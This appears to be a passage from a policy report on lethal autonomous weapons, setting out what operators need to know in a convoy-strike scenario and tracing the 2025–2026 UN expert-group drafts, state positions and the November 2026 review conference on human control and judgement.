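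Suppose Alpha uses loitering munitions that an operator can watch and call off. No target profile can distinguish the commercial truck carrying munitions from any other commercial truck, so unless intelligence identifies it, the weapons may search only for armoured vehicles and military trucks.

In a harder version of the scenario, even the military trucks look like commercial ones, so only the two armoured vehicles can be distinguished from civilian traffic. Destroying them might not stop any crates from arriving, so the attack would achieve much less and could justify much less civilian harm. An operator who didn't know the purpose of the attack might narrow the target profile to be safe and make the attack almost pointless.

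Alpha could divide the knowledge like this:

| What someone must know | Who is responsible | What the operator must be told |
|---|---|---|
| Why the convoy matters | Commander | The aim is to stop the supplies, so the attack has no purpose once they have arrived |
| What is in the convoy | Planner | The expected vehicles, route and time, and how reliable this information is |
| Which vehicles are lawful targets | Legal adviser advises, commander decides | What the weapons may strike, and that unidentified commercial vehicles are off limits |
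| How many civilians use the road at night | Planner | The expected number of cars, and the number at which to stop |
| How much civilian harm would be excessive | Planner estimates the harm, legal adviser advises, commander decides | The limit, without the full reasoning |
| Whether blocking the road would work as well | Planner compares, commander decides | Nothing, unless the commander changes the plan |
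| How cloud and jamming affect the weapons | Planner | The conditions in which they become unreliable |
| What is happening on the road now | Operator | Whom to report it to |

The operator needs to know the plan's main assumptions, in a form they can check on the screen, but not the whole plan. Suppose the plan assumes two armoured vehicles and four appear. Beta may have strengthened the escort, or there may still be only two, since electronic interference creates duplicate tracks in one version of the scenario. In either case the plan no longer matches the screen, but an operator who did not know to expect two vehicles would have no reason to hesitate.

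The convoy might also turn onto a side road before the bridge. The weapons might still recognise its vehicles, but the planner estimated the civilian harm from an attack at the bridge, not beside the houses on the side road. An operator who knows the expected route can see that the estimate no longer applies.

Some changes never appear on the operator's screen. If headquarters learns that the special munitions have gone by another road, somebody has to tell the operator, so the plan should name that person. It should also set an expiry time for the order, in case the news does not get through.

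### The operator's minimum

The operator in this scenario needs to know the purpose of the strike, its limits, when to stop, the weapon's weaknesses and whom to ask. How much they need to know about each depends on their role. The table gives a minimum for three roles. The Dutch advisers' 2015 position is close to the first column, and their 2021 position is close to the second. The third column follows from Amoroso and Tamburrini's default rule that a person must choose every target, which means the weapon is no longer autonomous.

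| | Planning supplies the control | The operator supervises the weapon | The operator chooses every target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Enough to notice before activation that the order is out of date | Also, what would make the attack pointless while the weapon is active | Enough to judge what each target is worth |
| Limits | Area, time and types of target | Also, how much civilian harm the commander will accept | The same limits, within which the operator judges each strike |
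| When to stop | Reasons not to activate the weapon | Reasons to call it off, and what it will do if the link fails | Any serious doubt about a target |
| Weaknesses | Conditions in which nobody should use the weapon | Also, what its mistakes look like on the screen | Also, what its sensors cannot show about a target |
| Whom to ask | Someone who can change the order before activation | Someone the operator can reach while the weapon is active | Someone with recent information about the target |

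Even under the first column, an operator must know more than which button to press. The other columns also depend on the weapon's design. Amoroso and Tamburrini want displays that present the machine's data in terms people can understand and explain why it has suggested an action or is about to take one. They acknowledge that this is difficult for systems that use machine learning, but would not count such a system as under meaningful control until its displays can do this.

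An operator with little knowledge can still have the authority to stop an attack. Someone who sees twelve civilian cars where the plan allowed for five can call off the weapons without knowing the convoy's military value. But they would need to know that value to launch the weapons again or let them search further down the road. It would make sense to let operators stop an attack on their own authority but require the commander's approval to extend one. The military drawback is that the convoy may escape while the operator waits for an answer. Cherry and Johnson place the duty to suspend a disproportionate attack on the commander, although they accept that others in the command can also act on it. If only the commander may stop the weapons, the operator's warning must reach the commander in time to prevent the strike.

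The positions still differ over what should happen if nobody can intervene. Suppose Beta's jamming cuts the link ten minutes after activation. Under the Dutch advisers' 2015 position, the attack at the bridge may continue if the planners allowed for a lost link and confined the weapons to a small enough area and a short enough time. Under their 2021 position, the operator should be able to watch and intervene, so the weapons should stop attacking when the link fails. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not have let the weapons choose their own targets on that road. The disagreement is about whether a person must still be judging the attack when the weapon strikes, so a better briefing would not settle it.

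## What states have agreed, and refused to agree, about operators' knowledge

After more than a decade of debate in Geneva, states largely agree that the people who use an autonomous weapon should understand it. They agree much less about what those people should know about the surrounding war, or whether anyone must still be judging the attack when the weapon strikes.

### The Guiding Principles and two stronger proposals

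In 2019 the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven Guiding Principles on autonomous weapons. Under these principles, people remain responsible for decisions to use the weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Interaction between people and machines should ensure that any use is lawful, but it "may take various forms" and happen at various stages of a weapon's life. How much interaction is needed depends on the weapon and the operational context.

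The principles are not binding and do not specify anything an operator must know. A state could argue that its designers and planners supply all the human involvement an attack needs, and that the operator only has to follow instructions.

Two other proposals in the talks would have required more. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* quotes a list of possible points of consensus, one of which was that a human operator or commander "exercises judgement over the operational context". That person would have had to think about the setting of an attack as well as the weapon. Switzerland proposed that interfaces should support "human cognitive involvement", which concerns the operator's thinking as well as the interface itself.

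Neither phrase appears in the UN expert group's draft as of December 2025. The draft's only requirement for displays is "understandable human-machine interfaces". A sailor may find a display easy to understand but stop thinking about it after six quiet hours.

### The draft of 18 December 2025

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) from 2024 to 2026, kept a draft that he revised as the talks went on. The December version is GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The group had provisionally agreed on its wording, on the understanding that no part was final until the whole text was.

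| Subject | What somebody must know or judge | Who | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of an attack | What the weapon will do in the circumstances, well enough to limit it | Not specified | Ban on use if this is impossible |
| Legal assessment | Whether the weapon's identification, selection and engagement of targets will have lawful effects | "A human" | Should |
| Limits on use | Which types of target, how long, how large an area and how many engagements | "Those responsible for their use" | Should |
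| Training | What the weapon can and cannot do in the expected circumstances | The chain of command and operators | Should |
| Interfaces | What the display means | Not specified | Should |
| Automation bias | When not to trust the machine, by implication | Not specified | Should, "as much as possible" |

The ban on unforeseeable effects is the strongest of these provisions and the main one that requires knowledge of the conflict. A user who sends loitering munitions to search a valley for military trucks cannot anticipate their effects without some idea of how many civilian trucks use the road. But the draft does not list the facts to establish about the parties, the civilians or the course of the fighting, so users must work out for themselves what they need to know.

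The clause on legal assessment does not specify which human makes the assessment or when. A lawyer at headquarters could make it three weeks before the attack, or an operator could make it while watching a truck come into view. People who think planning gives humans enough control and people who want a judgement close to the strike could both accept the clause, which probably helped keep it in the text.

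The draft also doesn't require anybody to watch the weapon. Under it, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a munition with a reliable self-deactivation timer could comply even if nobody was monitoring it. A separate clause would prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. This would protect the judgement the user made beforehand without requiring the user to reassess it.

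The training provisions are the most detailed, and they are mostly about the weapon. Personnel should understand their instructions and the capabilities and limitations of the weapon's autonomous functions. States should also take measures to prevent and reduce automation bias, but the draft does not specify any, so an army might comply just by giving personnel a lecture on overtrust.

This emphasis on the machine is common. The Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a research paper for a member of the German parliament, lists having information about the system and understanding it as the first criterion for effective human control. The other criteria are predictability, monitoring, effective means of intervening and clear responsibility.

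Some of the draft's language had already softened by December. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a draft from November 2024 would have banned weapons that lacked context-appropriate human control and judgement. A year later, the draft affirmed that such judgement and control "is needed" and listed measures by which states "should" ensure it.

### Nothing about the wider plan

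The December draft mentions "mission parameters" and "scale of the operation", but not the purpose of the mission or the operation. No clause requires the user to know what a strike is supposed to achieve, or to call off the weapon once that has been achieved by other means.

In the example of the road bridge with the family beneath it, the attacker could use the same weapon, target, area, time limit and trained operator whether the aim was to delay Monday's convoy or to trap Thursday's brigade. Both attacks would then satisfy every specific measure in the draft equally well, and only its general requirement to respect proportionality would distinguish them.

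That requirement partly justifies the omission. Nobody can apply the proportionality rule without some idea of the military advantage, so the drafters may have thought it unnecessary to mention the plan. But they repeated other duties already in IHL, including the ban on attacking civilians. A likelier reason, though no delegation seems to have given it, is that armies do not want an international text to settle who may see their plans. A clause requiring somebody who can stop the weapon to know the purpose of the attack, but not the whole plan, would avoid that problem.

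### From the draft to the final report

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report, which is not a treaty, contains "a set of elements of an instrument" that states might later turn into binding or voluntary rules, or might not use at all.

Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the report's affirmation that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and its restrictions on weapons that cannot comply. But it called the text "significantly watered down" and blamed Russia and the United States, among others. Several of the changes concern what people must know or consider:

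| Subject | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the weapon | States ensure that people understand it | The same | People "can" understand it |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | No mention | Required | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard | Included | Removed |
| Law that use must comply with | International law, especially IHL | The same | IHL only |

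The change from understanding to being able to understand matters most for operators, because a clear manual would make a weapon understandable even if nobody on the ship had read it. In den Bosch told delegates on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, so states should instead ensure that the weapon can be understood, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He is right that no government can guarantee what a sailor understands, but armed forces routinely examine pilots before letting them fly, and they could examine operators too.

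The text included predictability only briefly. In January, critics complained that it was missing (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). The July draft included it, and delegates spent part of the last week debating how much predictability to require. Australia wanted weapons to be sufficiently predictable and explainable "to inform the human judgment", and United Nations transcripts show Singapore supporting a qualifier such as "adequately". Britain thought a weapon's behaviour and outputs should be explainable to those who decide on its development and use. Ukraine, which was using such technology in war, regarded the clause as common sense because any responsible user must care whether a weapon is reliable.

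Others doubted that the terms belonged in a legal text. The United Arab Emirates questioned what standard they set. Britain wanted to keep explainability but pointed out that none of "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" has a distinct legal meaning. Some delegates also seemed to take "traceable" to mean that investigators could trace a strike to a responsible person, whereas engineers mean that they can reconstruct how the software reached its output. These objections to loose wording are fair, but Australia's qualifier would have resolved most of them. Without the clause, the report contains less about the property that makes a user's forecast possible.

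The word "human" may also have moved within the text. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group that week, urged states to attach the word to both "judgment" and "control". The chair and Türkiye both spoke of "control and human judgment" when describing the finished text. If only the judgment has to be human, a state could argue that a timer or an electronic boundary provides the control.

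### When the user has picked the group

The report's definition of an autonomous weapon also depends partly on what the user knows. It covers a system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by its operator. The same paragraph uses the phrase "a specific group of targets". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded on the last day that the group understood this phrase to mean a group of targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of targets and the system picks the objects within it, the system still counts as autonomous.

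This is close to the Pentagon's "specific target group", and it has the same difficulty with tanks that scatter before the weapon arrives. It also gives armies a reason to find out more before they launch, because the rules for autonomous weapons may not apply to a user who has identified one column of tanks, though they do apply to a user who orders the same weapon to hunt tanks.

Aurel Sari raises another problem with the definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). It now covers any "combination" of weapons and components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. In a network of sensors, software and launchers, the component that finds the target and the one that confirms it may change between strikes. An operator trained on one combination may then use another whose weaknesses nobody has explained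 to them.

### Türkiye, Russia and the United States

In 2025 the chair put the main disagreement to delegates as a question, recorded in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The chair asked whether compliance with IHL always requires direct control or oversight while the weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise control more indirectly, before the weapon selects any targets.

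Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I and did not want the report to bind it to that treaty's rules indirectly. It also opposes any legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons.

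Türkiye's reading on constant control is reasonable. Even the December draft did not require constant control, and a rule that did would outlaw a ship's gun that fires automatically at missiles. The claim that there is no new standard is a smaller concession to armies than it sounds, because existing IHL already requires them to take feasible precautions.

Russia accepts that human control is important for complying with IHL, but wants each state to decide on its "specific forms and methods". Its delegate said this at a September meeting to prepare for the convention's review conference, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. But outsiders could hardly check whether a state complied if each state chose its own form of control, because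 even a state that trained its operators for only an afternoon could claim to comply.

The United States objects to the word "control". In March 2026 it proposed replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care". Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that several delegations opposed the concept of human control at the March session. In September the United States said the text should state legal rules accurately and clearly mark anything that was not a legal rule, since states have joined different treaties. According to ThePrint, the United States and Russia both hold that existing law is enough.

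The United States has a better argument for its wording than legal tidiness. In a 2018 working paper for the same talks, it described an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but reflexively presses a button to approve each strike the weapon recommends. This operator has plenty of control but exercises almost no judgement. Roff and Moyes used much the same example to argue for meaningful human control, so the two sides are closer on the operator's state of mind than their different terms suggest.

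The problem with "good faith" is that a commander who sincerely believes a road is empty can meet the standard without having asked anyone. The Galić case's test of a reasonably well-informed person is stricter, because it covers what the commander should have found out. "Care" might be as strict if it included a duty to inquire, but that is open to interpretation.

### What the ICRC and the campaigners wanted added

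The ICRC urged states to adopt the July draft but considered it incomplete. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and restoring a limit from earlier drafts, which would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships.

Both would reduce what the user has to find out about the conflict. The ICRC also gave reasons that have little to do with a soldier's knowledge. Police forces might acquire weapons built to target people, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary. Armed groups and criminals might get them too. The ICRC also warned that without specific limits, the text would merely restate IHL.

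The real dispute with Türkiye, the United States and Russia is over that last point. These states see a restatement of existing law as the right result, or at least the most they can accept. The ICRC thinks the existing rules leave too much to users who must judge strikes in advance and cannot see them. Human Rights Watch shares the ICRC's aim of banning weapons that target people and also wants references to human rights law, but it was willing to leave both for later negotiations. In *Box IV* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots treated understanding a weapon's effects in context as essential to human control, and wanted the provisions on understanding to become binding duties.

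Austria, which supports a treaty, objected to leaving the matter to national policy because many different interpretations could undermine the law. It also complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. But along with Switzerland, Belgium and others, it accepted a weaker text than it wanted to have a common basis for the next stage.

### What the Pentagon requires of its own forces

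American policy is more specific than the American position in Geneva. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, last reissued in 2023, binds the US armed forces whatever happens at the UN. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must also use "appropriate care" and comply with the law of war, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The March 2026 phrase "judgement and care" closely follows the directive's wording.

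The directive also requires training and doctrine to teach operators and commanders how the weapon's autonomy works, what it can do and where it fails in realistic conditions. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the weapon's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

Most of this knowledge is about the weapon, as in the UN drafts. The directive leaves what a user must know about civilians or the enemy to the law of war and the rules of engagement. Its closest link to the wider plan is the requirement that a weapon operate within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, but a weapon can stay within those limits long after the reason for the attack no longer applies.

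The word "appropriate" lets commanders treat a ship's gun differently from a munition over a village, which a single fixed standard would not. It also makes it hard to show that anyone has failed to meet the requirement. The requirements may change in the rewrite that the president ordered in June 2026.

### The review conference of November 2026

By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were among the convention's 128 members, so supporters had a majority for the first time. But the conference takes such decisions by consensus, so one state can block them.

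*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two earlier plans. Seven countries from different regions proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days a year in 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

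The conference met in Geneva from 16 November and adopted neither plan as a mandate for a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), the United States had wanted a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. States instead gave the experts two years to draw up international rules, and did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. Ziegler calls the result a minimal consensus.

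Until the experts finish, what an operator must know depends on existing IHL and on their own force's orders and training. For example, two allied navies could use the same gun in automatic mode in the same strait, but only one might require the operator to know the ferry timetable.
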